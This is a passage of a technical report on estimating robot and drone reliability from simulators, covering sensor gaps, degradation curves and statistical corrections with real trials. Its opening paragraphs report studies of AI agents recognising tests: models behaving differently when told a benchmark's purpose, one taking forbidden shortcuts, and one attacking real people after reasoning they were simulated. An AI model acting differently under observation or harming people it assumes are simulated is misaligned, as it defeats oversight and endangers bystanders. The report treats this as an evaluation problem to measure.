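The agent's suspicion that it is being tested acts like a condition missing from the map. If the agent suspects a test in nearly every test episode but seldom in operation, the reliability estimate in every cell may be too high or too low, and more runs in the same simulator will not reveal the error.

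Tests can overestimate or underestimate a model's reliability in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

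In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told two Claude models that their environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 did so in 53%, down from 57%. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it affected Fable 5.2 more than the bare statement that Hsu and Arnesen used. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

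No fixed correction will therefore suit every model or cell. The developer can instead treat the signs of a test as another condition, and run the same tasks with a statement that this is a test, without one, and with material from real use. If the results differ greatly, the cell's success rate is a poor forecast. Material from real use also makes tests harder to recognise. In the OpenAI study, models judged that they were being evaluated about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones, and much less often than in traditional tests.

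During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On a reliability map, an episode like this should count as a failure whether or not the model believed its targets were real.

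## Measuring the gap in sensor data between training and operation

A robot's sensor gap is the difference in sensor data quality between training and use. It can arise without a simulator. For example, a drone trained entirely on real flights would still face a sensor gap if the operator fitted a cheaper camera. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes the sim-to-real gap from domain shift, which is a difference between the data used in training and the data met in deployment.

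### How sensor data differ and how this affects decisions

Some of the examples below involve lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

| Difference | Example | Possible effect on the policy's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Distance readings scatter around the true value | The drone swerves to avoid something that is not there |
| Dropouts | A window returns no lidar pulse | The policy treats the window as open space |
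| Delay | Images arrive 0.2 seconds late | At 10 m/s, the drone steers by where it was 2 m ago |
| Range | Obstacles show up at 30 m instead of 50 m | At 10 m/s, the time to react falls from 5 seconds to 3 |
| Resolution | Fewer beams or pixels fall on each object | A thin cable passes between two beams |
| Calibration | A knock turns the camera by 2° | An object 30 m away seems to be 1 m to one side |
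| Weather | Fog lowers the contrast of the image | The policy reacts to a tree too late |
| Interference | Two sonars use the same frequency | A vehicle reacts to an echo of another vehicle's signal |

A policy can reduce some of these errors by combining readings. If each distance reading has an independent random error of 1 m, the average of 25 readings has an error of about 0.2 m. But a 1 m calibration error stays the same however many readings the policy combines, and waiting for more readings adds delay.

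According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators often leave out latency, drift in motion sensors and GPS errors caused by reflected signals. A simulator that includes a fault may still put it in the wrong places. *NIDAR* (2026) attributes missing lidar returns partly to random sensor noise and partly to materials such as glass that reflect little light back, and *DRUM* (2026) notes that returns often go missing around car windows. A developer who deletes lidar points at random can therefore match the number of missing points without reproducing the window-sized gaps.

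### Underwater vehicles at Talisman Sabre 2025

Several of these differences occurred together when a team took learned behaviour from a simulator to the sea for Talisman Sabre 2025, a military exercise held mainly by the United States and Australia. *Use of Simulation to train AI for swarm based underwater behavior* (Drewes, Choroszucha and Cruz, 2025) describes four small underwater vehicles that patrol in formation. When one detects an intruding vehicle with its sonar, the group must choose a member to follow the intruder while the others close the gap.

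The team trained a neural network to make that choice. AFSIM, a US military simulator, supplied 20,074 samples with the vehicles' positions, speeds, headings and detections, but without currents, heading errors or position errors. A formula gave the correct answer for each sample by adding up penalties for sending each vehicle, based on factors such as its distance from the intercept point and the effort of re-forming the group.

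The network trained on 80% of the samples. On the remaining 20%, its best agreement with the formula was 99.55% in one version and 97.73% in the other. One version also considered battery levels. The paper's text attributes both figures to that version, but probably only the lower one belongs to it, because the battery levels were random and made the choice harder to predict.

These percentages measure how well the network reproduced a formula, not how often the group would catch an intruder. The formula also selected one of the four vehicles far more often than the others, so a network that always selected that vehicle would often have matched the formula.

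Next, the team connected the behaviour to a digital twin, a simulation of the vehicle supplied by its maker, Vatn Systems. The twin could produce only generic output in place of the sonar's data, and every message sent between the simulated vehicles arrived. The team also rehearsed the manoeuvres on small ground robots with lidar instead of sonar, which tested the logic of the manoeuvres but not how they would cope with real sonar data.

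At sea, the surface, the seabed and debris cluttered the sonar data. Messages arrived late, and some team manoeuvres failed. One vehicle would detect the intruder and assign another to follow it, but the intruder was out of range by the time the second vehicle received the message. The sonar reaches 50 m, and if two vehicles move apart at 2 m/s each, a ten-second delay adds 40 m to the distance between them. Lost messages and a low data rate are the more likely causes of the delays, because the vehicles broadcast to one another and their messages can collide. The speed of sound in water is unlikely to be the main cause, since sound crosses the 5 to 20 m between neighbouring vehicles in about a hundredth of a second.

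The team added filtering to the sonar data and changed the manoeuvres so that the vehicles sent fewer messages and relied more on predicting the intruder's path. They also modelled how much information the vehicles could share, and when, and used logs from the sea trials to update the simulations and the behaviour, but they did not update AFSIM itself.

Drewes and colleagues built the system they describe, and they report no success rate at sea, although the programme had set a target of 70% for detection and tracking. The paper therefore shows which sensor and communication faults caused trouble but not how many interceptions each one prevented. Some of the trouble would have been easy to find earlier. Drewes and colleagues note that even a simple simulation with fixed delays and lost messages can serve for early tests.

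### Recording matched scenes and comparing the signals

A developer can look for such problems before the first mission by recording matched scenes, comparing the signals, comparing the perception stage's errors, and then lowering sensor quality in steps to see when the task fails.

Matched scenes contain the same objects in the same places, seen from the same position, once in training conditions and once in reality. Without matching, the comparison may measure differences in scene content instead of the gap in sensor data. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025) found that conventional image features separated different real datasets but grouped real datasets with their simulated copies, so the features reflected what the images showed more than how they were made.

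*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares sensor data from a small model car and a simulated copy of it in matched scenes. Motion-capture cameras tracked the real car and the obstacles, and the simulator placed its copies at the same positions. The researchers recorded 100 synchronised samples for each of eight obstacle arrangements. The structural similarity index, which reflects local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images, averaged only 0.21 for the camera images. Readings from the car's depth sensor, which works like a short-range lidar, matched more closely. The simulated readings differed from the real ones by 0.1 m on average, although the largest error in a scan was typically about 1.1 m.

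A low similarity score does not show whether the simulator is too easy or too hard. A network trained on real camera images also drove the car. On a track with an obstacle on a bend, it succeeded in all five real runs and failed in all five simulated ones. In a second room with a busier background, it failed in all three real runs and succeeded in all three simulated ones.

The best statistic depends on the sensor. For thermal cameras, *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) lists measures of brightness, fine texture and edges. For lidar, Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations*, counted how many points fell on a pedestrian or a vehicle as it moved away from the sensor. They divided the distance into 1 m bins and calculated

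score = max(0, 1 − average of |sᵢ − rᵢ| / rᵢ),

where sᵢ and rᵢ are the average numbers of simulated and real points in bin i. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

They compared a real lidar with three versions of it in the CARLA driving simulator:

| Simulated lidar | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 128 evenly spaced beams, as on the data sheet | 0.213 | 0.267 |
| 104 evenly spaced beams in the central zone only | 0.558 | 0.656 |
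| 128 beams at the real sensor's angles | 0.559 | 0.709 |

The first version had the right number of beams, field of view and points per second, but it spaced the beams evenly, about 0.3° apart. The real sensor concentrates most of its beams near the horizon, as little as 0.1° apart. At 100 m, about ten of its beams would cross a standing adult, compared with only three in the first version. A policy tested with the first version would get too little data about distant people and, as the researchers found, too much about nearby objects.

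Even at the best score, 0.709, the number of points was wrong by 29% on average. The researchers analysed one run for each combination, so small differences between scores may be due to chance. The formula also penalises extra points more than missing ones. A simulator that doubles every count scores 0, while one that halves every count scores 0.5. For a drone that has to detect obstacles, missing points in the real data may be the more dangerous error, so the developer should check the counts at each distance as well as the score.

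Signal statistics also measure differences that do not affect the task. *Instant LiDAR* (2026) points out that missing background points can worsen a reconstruction score without changing which objects a detector finds, while a local distortion of one object can affect whether the detector finds it.

### Comparing the errors of the perception stage

The perception stage turns sensor data into estimates, such as the position of an obstacle. The developer can run this stage on both halves of each matched pair, measure its errors against the true positions, and compare the errors between the halves.

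A stronger test bypasses the perception stage. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with a second driving system, which located obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. On the track with the obstacle on a bend, it failed in four of eight real runs and in none of eight simulated ones. When the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded. If the four failures had been spread at random over the 16 real runs, there would have been only about a 4% chance of all four falling among the eight runs that used the sensor. The perception stage was therefore the likely cause, though there were few runs.

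This would have been hard to predict from an average depth error of 0.1 m. *INDOOR-LiDAR* (2025) argues that lidar suits transfer from simulation because shapes and sizes differ less between simulation and the real world than visual appearance does. That may be true on average, but a few bad readings of one obstacle can cause a crash.

The errors of a perception stage can also be mapped separately. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, studied a network that helps an unmanned aircraft taxi along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. The researchers trained it on flight simulator images of clear weather at noon. They then fitted a Gaussian process to 600 images from clear and overcast noons to predict the network's error from features the network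 computes.

On new images from the same two conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. These figures are close to the 68% and 95% expected from a bell curve, so the predictions were fairly well calibrated. In fog at noon and in clear weather at 6 pm, the predicted standard deviation was noticeably larger, and the researchers concluded that neither the network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted in those conditions. A grid of weather by time of day, coloured by this standard deviation, would make a useful layer of the probability map.

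But such a layer would show unfamiliarity more than error. The variance of a Gaussian process does not directly reflect the results, so its increase in fog shows that the images differed from the earlier ones, not that the network's estimates were worse. Asaadi and colleagues report no comparison of predicted and actual errors in fog or in the evening. The uncertainty was also high for about the first 350 images of one clear noon run, which they attribute to too few samples of that part of the data. All the images came from a simulator, and they left for later work how sensor error relates to the chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline.

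Some policies go straight from images to actions without a separate perception stage. The developer can compare the actions that such a policy chooses for the two images in a matched pair, but the same action may depend on different features of each image. For example, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, describe a network that steers by lane markings in the real image and by a flaw in the sky in the synthetic one. To detect such differences, they searched for a small change to each image that would shift the network's output by a set amount. They then mapped the pixels that had to change, as evidence of what the network relied on, and compared the maps for the two images.

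The researchers tested ten image generators with three driving networks. Similarity in the images or outputs was at best a weak guide to similarity in the evidence. A developer who chose the generator with the most realistic pictures could therefore test the policy on cues that real scenes do not contain. The method depends on several settings in the search for the small change, and the researchers offer it as a diagnostic, not as proof of safety.

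### Lowering sensor quality in steps

Signal and perception errors matter only if they affect the task. A degradation curve shows how the success rate changes as one sensor fault gets worse, with everything else held constant.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for general-purpose robot models in simulation. It changed eleven features of the robot's set-up one at a time, including the camera's position, the calibration between camera and arm, and the control rate. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) blurred the images of a simulated household robot. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) tested policies from two learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO, on a simulated robot in a maze 10 m wide. The maze contained a square zone where the robot's lidar readings became very noisy, and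 the study enlarged this zone in steps up to 7 m wide.

| Test | Fault | Success without the fault | Success as the fault grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, eight models | Eleven changes to the set-up, averaged | 93.2% | 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1%, 50.9% |
| *RoboCasa-Shift* | Blurred images | 73.8% | 55.0%, 22.5%, 0% |
| Wisniewski and colleagues, TD3 | Zone of lidar noise | 87.2% | 51.4% in the largest zone |
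| Wisniewski and colleagues, PPO | Zone of lidar noise | 83.0% | 35.2% in the largest zone |

The average over eleven changes hides large differences between them. At the middle of the five levels, success ranged from 44.8% with a moved camera to 93.1% with random errors in the arm position reported to the policy. A larger change also does not always reduce success more. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, the loss in success from tilting the camera was zero at the first level, 18.8 percentage points at the second and 13.8 at the third. Testing only the worst level could therefore miss a greater loss at a milder one.

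The effect of a fault depends on where it enters the system. The errors in reported arm position did no harm in the tests by Cui and colleagues, probably because the models located the arm with their cameras. But the same kind of noise, at 2 cm, cut one model's success rate from 96% to 47% when it was added to the position estimate that the model's arm controller used. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another set of simulated tests, models kept on average only 39% of their normal success rate when noise affected the gripper's reported position. The two benchmarks used different models, and the size of the noise or the point where it entered may also have differed. A developer should therefore measure the curve for the actual policy and record which part of the system receives the faulty data.

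Training against one kind of fault may not help with another. Cui and colleagues compared two models of the same design, one of which had extra training with altered images. The model with extra training did better when the camera moved or turned (78.7% against 59.0% for a moved camera), but no better when the calibration between camera and arm was wrong (66.3% against 67.3%). The calibration error changed how the arm carried out commands but did not change the images.

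*Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* (Costello and Xu, 2021) uses such measurements to set limits on sensor error. Costello and Xu simulated a surveillance drone that must withdraw when a hostile aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles and flee when it comes within 10. The drone locates the aircraft by combining a radar and an infrared sensor. They tested three levels of error in direction, elevation and range for each sensor, 729 combinations in all, and fitted an equation that predicts how far the estimated position is from the true one. Four senior naval officers judged that a position error of 800 m was tolerable at the outer distance and 400 m at the inner one, and the equation shows which combinations stay within those limits.

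The equation was off by an average of 6% to 9% on 25 new combinations. But the simulator used the same sequence of random errors in every run and only changed their scale, so the 729 runs cover only one random sequence. This may be why the equation predicts a smaller position error when the radar's range error grows. A developer who copies the method should repeat each combination with new random errors.

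### Adding sensor quality to the map

The invented drone succeeded in 90 of 100 simulated deliveries in the dark. Suppose the simulator had only dimmed the picture, without the extra noise that a real camera produces in low light. The 90% would then describe a night flight with a daylight-quality image. After adding noise in steps, the developer might find the following:

| Camera noise in the dark cell, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 | Successes |
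|---|---|
| Below 5 | 90 of 100 |
| 5 to 15 | 82 of 100 |
| Above 15 | 55 of 100 |

Camera noise now belongs on the map as a condition, and the developer should check how often each noise level occurs in recorded night images. The drone must also be able to calculate the noise measure in flight. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) shows that calculating such a measure from images is feasible. Its software estimates the noise and the blocked area in each picture, and starts to restore the picture when the noise reaches 12 on the same scale or something covers at least 3.5% of the view.

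Adding every fault in the first table of this section would make the map unmanageable. As with other conditions, the developer can leave out a fault whose curve stays flat over the whole range that occurs in operation, after testing it a few times together with gusts and darkness.

### When training without noise works better

Even when a developer knows how noisy the live data are, adding the same noise to the training does not always help. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 60 variations of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. The noisy variations added random amounts to the probabilities of what happens next, so that a ghost could occasionally make a move that the normal rules forbid. In several of these games, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy version than agents trained in that version.

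The noise in this study affected how the world responded, not what the agent observed, so the study is only indirect evidence about sensors. The games were also small, and the main experiments used simple learning methods that store a value for every combination of situation and action. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that the effect still needs testing outside games and with deep reinforcement learning. Adding wind to the training seems to have helped the army-funded drone described in the first section considerably.

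The researchers found that the noise-free agents tended to win when both kinds of agent had explored similar situations and actions during training. When their exploration differed more, the agents trained in the noisy game tended to do better. The paper reports correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the noise-free agents' advantage. Under the paper's definitions, positive values would mean the opposite, so a sign or a definition is probably wrong.

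The maze experiments by Wisniewski and colleagues are closer to the sensor problem, and their results are mixed. Among policies trained with TD3, those trained without lidar noise did best at every noise level. For PPO, training with a small noisy zone raised the success rate in the largest noisy zone from 35.2% to 54.0%, but lowered it in a noise-free maze from 83.0% to 68.0%.

Training with noise also changed how PPO failed. In 100 runs with the largest zone, the policy trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times, often because it stopped when its readings became unreliable. The policy trained with noise reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times. The reward penalized running out of time as heavily as crashing, so it gave the second policy no incentive for caution. An operator who can recover a stopped drone but not a crashed one might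 prefer the first policy despite its lower success rate. The developer should train one policy with noise and one without, test both along the whole degradation curve, and count crashes separately from other failures.

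## Correcting simulator results with real trials

Measuring sensor data can show why a simulator is wrong, but not how far its success rates are off. To find that out, a developer needs paired trials, in which the policy attempts the same task instance once in the simulator and once in reality. Real attempts take time and can damage the robot, so the developer may have thousands of simulator runs but only a few dozen pairs.

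### The simulator's average plus a correction

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that combines the two kinds of result. In its simplest form, the estimated real success rate is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first term is the average result of N simulator runs. The second, which corrects the first, is the average difference between the real result Yᵢ and the simulated result fᵢ in n separate pairs. SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many automatic predictions with a few reliable labels. For example, people might classify a small set of galaxy images by hand while a computer vision model classifies the rest.

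Suppose a second invented drone succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. The developer then flies 40 more deliveries both in the simulator and in reality:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 23 | 7 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 9 |

The average difference is (1 − 7) / 40, or −15 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 65%. The real flights alone give 24 in 40, or 60%. The two estimates differ because the simulator succeeded in only 75% of the paired deliveries, compared with 80% of the 1,000. The paired deliveries seem to have been slightly harder than usual, and the correction allows for this.

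The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(Var(Y − f) / n + Var(f) / N) = √(0.1775 / 40 + 0.16 / 1,000) = 0.068.

The standard error for the 40 real flights alone is √(0.24 / 40) = 0.077. Without the simulator, the developer would need about 52 real flights to reach 0.068, so the method needs about 23% fewer. The result is still imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval from 52% to 78%. More simulation would hardly help, because the 1,000 runs contribute less than 4% of the variance.

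The method doesn't require an accurate simulator, but it does require that the situations be independent draws from one distribution, that the developer choose at random which of them to repeat in reality, and that the score have known limits, such as 0 and 1. If the developer flies the real trials only on mild days, the correction won't account for the simulator's errors in strong gusts.

### The reported saving

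Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and scored partial progress, such as a successful grasp, as well as full success. The first of two policies had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The second was π0, the general-purpose robot policy, after further training on seven objects.

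With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, SureSim's 90% confidence interval for the first policy was 0.160 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. The researchers estimated that SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials for the first policy, and over 20% fewer for π0, than real trials alone would have needed to produce intervals of the same width.

The reported variances would allow larger savings, up to about 48% and 35%. The actual savings are probably smaller partly because SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores, which makes them wider than intervals based on the standard error.

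The experiment did not fully meet the method's assumptions. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the researchers took the additional simulated objects from a different collection and removed those unlike any real object. In simulation, π0 scored 0.820 on average with the paired objects and 0.772 with the additional ones. The correction would therefore lower its average real score from 0.825 to about 0.78. If the additional objects were harder than those the researchers wanted to test, the corrected score is too low.

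### When the correction gains nothing

Suppose the second drone's 40 pairs had come out differently, with both flights succeeding in 18 pairs, only the simulated flight in 12, only the real flight in 6 and neither in 4. There are still 30 simulated successes and 24 real ones, so the corrected estimate is again 65%. But the simulated result no longer helps predict the real one, because the real flight succeeds 60% of the time whether or not the simulated flight does. The standard error rises to 0.104, which 22 real flights alone could have matched.

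With plenty of simulator runs, the correction helps only if the difference between real and simulated results, Y − f, varies less than the real result Y. This requires the correlation between paired results to exceed σ_f / (2σ_Y), where σ_f and σ_Y are the standard deviations of f and Y. For the second drone, this threshold is 0.44, which the correlation exceeds in the first set of pairs (0.59) but not in the second (zero).

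Badithela and colleagues found both situations with a single policy, π0. When it started from four object positions, one of them harder than the rest, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.59. Without the hard position, it fell to −0.05, apparently because the simulator predicted little beyond which position was hard. The remaining real scores averaged 0.98 with a variance of 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, so simulation could not improve the estimate.

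A simulator that always gives the same result neither improves nor worsens the estimate. If every simulated run fails, as in ROBOGATE's tests of GR00T, the formula returns the success rate of the real trials.

The developer can often raise the correlation between simulated and real results without more real trials. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in the real and simulated trials of each pair. They also ran each paired simulation from 20 starting points within a 2 cm square around the real one and averaged the scores, which removed much of the chance variation from the simulated result. A drone developer could record the wind during each real flight and replay it in the simulator. The further simulator runs would then need recorded winds too, because if they used artificial gusts, the correction would be for a different simulation.

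### Giving the simulator less weight

SureSim always applies the full difference between the simulated averages. Control variates, an older statistical technique, scale it by a factor β:

estimate = Ȳ + β(f̄ₐₗₗ − f̄ₚₐᵢᵣₛ).

Here Ȳ is the average real result, f̄ₚₐᵢᵣₛ is the average simulated result in the pairs and f̄ₐₗₗ is the average simulated result in the larger set of runs. With β = 1 the formula gives SureSim's estimate, and with β = 0 it gives the average of the real trials. The best β is approximately the covariance of the paired results divided by the variance of the simulated results. For the second drone's first set of pairs, this gives β = 0.67, an estimate of 63% and a standard error of 0.063. For the second set it gives β = 0, so the useless simulator doesn't affect the estimate.

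*Sim2Val* (2025) applies control variates to self-driving cars, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. At intersections, 138 paired scenes gave as narrow an interval for the closest distance to other road users as 807 real scenes would have without the simulator. The correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.995. A drone developer who records only success or failure is unlikely to get a correlation that high, because the outcome of a whole delivery is much harder to reproduce than a distance in a reconstructed drive.

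With few pairs, control variates can give a confidence interval that is too narrow, because the developer has to estimate β and the remaining variance from those pairs and may underestimate the variance. Badithela and colleagues tested this with two versions of a simulator, one of which stood in for reality. As they added simulations, the intervals from control variates contained the true value less often. SureSim's wider intervals are therefore safer for claims that others will rely on, but control variates can be useful for the developer's own planning.

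### Betting on the next result

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng use simulators to weight real trials. Before each trial, a set of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running average. The method places an imaginary bet on this prediction. The bet is larger when the expected difference from the average is large and the expected scatter is small. Simulators that predict well gain influence over later bets. The final estimate is the average of the real results, each weighted by its bet.

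The method works with biased simulators but does not remove their bias. Bets shrink as the running average approaches the simulators' prediction, so the estimate tends to settle near that prediction. This helps only if the prediction is roughly right.

The researchers tried the method on a robot arm that moved a small bucket to a target. Their "simulators" were abstract probability distributions with no connection to the robot. With 30 real trials, most banks of distributions gave a more accurate estimate of the placement error than a plain average did, but a bank of 17 deliberately skewed distributions did not. The comparison used 90 sets of 30 trials, all overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials, which also supplied the "true" value. It is therefore much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments would be.

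Imaginary winnings that fail to grow suggest that the simulators are not helping. If the bets had no predictive value, the chance of finishing with at least 20 times the starting stake would be at most 5%. However, Chen and colleagues caution that large winnings do not give the probability that the weighted estimate is better than a plain average.

### Correcting each cell of the map

All these methods estimate one average, but a simulator may be accurate in some cells and badly wrong in others. Suppose the developer of the first invented drone flies 25 pairs in each of its four cells:

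| Cell | Simulator map | Only the simulator succeeded | Only reality succeeded | Corrected by the average difference | Corrected by the cell's own difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 98% | 1 | 0 | 86% | 94% |
| Gusty | 85% | 2 | 1 | 73% | 81% |
| Dark | 90% | 5 | 0 | 78% | 70% |
| Gusty and dark | 60% | 7 | 2 | 48% | 40% |

The average difference is −12 points. Applying it everywhere makes daytime flights look worse than they are and night flights look better. An operator who would accept a success rate of 75% might then approve calm nights by mistake.

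Each cell's own correction avoids this but rests on only 25 pairs. In the dark cell, the correction has a standard error of 8 points, and in gusts at night it has one of 11. Partial pooling, which the report used earlier for success rates across tasks, can also be applied to the differences. If dᵤ is the difference in cell u and d̄ is the average over all cells, the pooled difference is

d̄ + w(dᵤ − d̄), where w = τ² / (τ² + sᵤ²).

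Here sᵤ is the standard error of the cell's own difference, and τ measures how much the true differences vary between cells. The four observed differences have a variance of 85, of which about 64 is due to chance, so τ² is about 21. For the dark cell, this gives a w of 0.25, a pooled difference of −14 points and a corrected success rate of 76%. The cell would just pass the operator's limit of 75%, so pulling differences towards the average can make a dangerous cell appear acceptable.

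Pooling works better between cells that share a cause of error. If the sensor comparison has shown that the simulator's night images lack camera noise, the developer has a reason to combine the two night cells, which together give a correction of −20 points with a standard error of about 7. The developer should decide on this grouping before looking at the flight results, because it is easy to find a convincing pattern in four noisy numbers. Here, the day and night corrections differ by 16 points with a standard error of 8, which is only borderline evidence of a real difference.

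With many cells, the developer can make the correction a function of the conditions, which Chen and colleagues describe as learning a correction b(x) for each situation x. One way is to fit a Gaussian process, the surrogate model described earlier, to the differences between paired results. A real flight in gusts of 8 m/s would then also adjust the simulated success rate at 9 m/s, but hardly affect the rate in calm air. This can take fewer real trials than mapping the success rate directly if the simulator's error changes more smoothly than the success rate.

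If the simulator is corrected cell by cell, the developer can fly more pairs where the simulator's results are most doubtful, as long as situations within each cell are chosen at random. Badithela and colleagues suggest, as future work, concentrating real trials where the gap is larger. But the saving within a cell may be smaller than the reported 20% to 25%. In their π0 experiment, the simulator helped mainly by distinguishing a hard position from easy ones, and if the map already gives that position its own cell, the developer knows the difference without the simulator.

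A corrected rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If one calm flight had succeeded in reality but failed in the simulator, and no calm flight had done the opposite, the correction would raise the rate from 98% to 102%. The developer should then report an estimate of 100% with its interval, since the true rate is probably lower.

### Two results for PolaRiS

Published comparisons of simulators with reality usually measure whether policies that score higher in simulation also score higher in real trials. *PolaRiS* reports an average correlation of 0.83 across five policies in six reconstructed scenes. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) report 0.911 for their own system, which builds a simulated scene from a single video. Their figure for PolaRiS is more than 0.59 lower, which puts it below about 0.32.

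The difference in set-up probably explains most of the disagreement. The PolaRiS team first trained every policy for 1,000 more steps on a mixture of its original data and about 350 demonstrations, recorded in 15 simulated scenes that were not part of the evaluation. The demonstrations were meant to adapt the policies to the look of simulated images. The team then compared the adapted policies in simulation with the original ones in reality. Ranawaka and colleagues ran the policies in both simulators without this extra training.

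PolaRiS's own tests agree with the low figure, as they also found the correlation too low to rank policies accurately without the extra training. *SimFoundry* therefore shows that PolaRiS depends on adapting the policy, not that the 0.83 was wrong. Each team built the system that did best in its own comparison, so an independent test of both would be more convincing.

After adaptation, the simulator map describes a slightly different policy from the one that will operate, and the extra training may have removed or added a weakness. Paired trials can still correct the average, because SureSim's formula works with any simulated score that the developer calculates the same way in the pairs and in the further runs. Individual simulated failures are less useful, because the original policy might not have failed in the same situations.

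Neither correlation is very precise as evidence about other policies. With five unrelated policies, a correlation of 0.83 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.20 to 0.99. Testing the same five policies in six scenes reduces the effect of chance in the scenes, but does not enlarge the sample of policies.

A simulator can also rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong, as in the *SO-101 Bench* comparison, where it was too optimistic. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three kinds of robot policy correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. The exception was one policy on one task, where the two rates matched. A high correlation across policies also does not show that SureSim would save real trials, because that depends on how closely simulated and real results correlate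 across individual trials of a single policy. A simulator could rank five drone policies perfectly and still be unable to predict which of one policy's flights will fail.

### The error depends on the policy

The varying gap in *DREAM* suggests that a correction measured with one policy may not suit another. *PolaRiS* likewise reports that one of its five policies, based on the PaliGemma model, transferred to simulation less well than the others.

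*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. The researchers compared six robot policies on a real arm and in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the same scenes. On a task that involved putting a toy aubergine in a sink, Open-π0, an open-source reproduction of π0, did very poorly in simulation but succeeded at a high rate on the real arm. SIMPLER matched reality well on another task, though, which was opening a drawer. The researchers concluded that SIMPLER's usefulness is "policy dependent".

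*Sim-as-eval* (2026), a later summary, reports that Open-π0 succeeded in 0 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones, and credits these results to *AutoEval*. The main text of *AutoEval* calls the simulated result very poor and the real success rate high, but gives neither number. If the summary's figures are right, the gap is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Open-π0 may have been unusually sensitive to the simulated images, or the connection between the policy and the simulator may have been faulty, as it was for GR00T in the same family of simulated tasks.

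Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, studied the same question outside robotics, with policies that decide how much stock a retailer orders. Their simulator replays recorded customer demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates what orders and stock levels would have been under a new policy. They compared its output with a year-long real deployment covering about 20,000 products by fitting a line through zero to the real and simulated quantities. A slope of 1 means the two agree in scale.

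| Quantity | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Stock | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Orders | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Deliveries received | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The simulator was most accurate for sales, which depend heavily on the recorded demand, and least accurate for orders and the resulting deliveries. The policy sets the orders, so these errors can change when the policy changes. The researchers suggest that practical constraints missing from the simulator altered some real orders.

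The researchers also simulated the new policy for products that had really used the old one. Agreement was worse for these products, and the researchers take this as evidence that the simulator's measured accuracy depends on the policy. They acknowledge that part of the disagreement arises because the two policies order different amounts. A clearer test would simulate each policy and compare the results with products that had used that policy. The study is a good reason to check a simulator again for each new policy, but the robot results are stronger evidence that a simulator's accuracy really changes with the policy.

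A developer who retrains the drone should fly new pairs before applying the old correction. The old pairs can still show which cells need the most attention. If a small new set gives similar differences, the developer can give the old pairs some weight, as in partial pooling.

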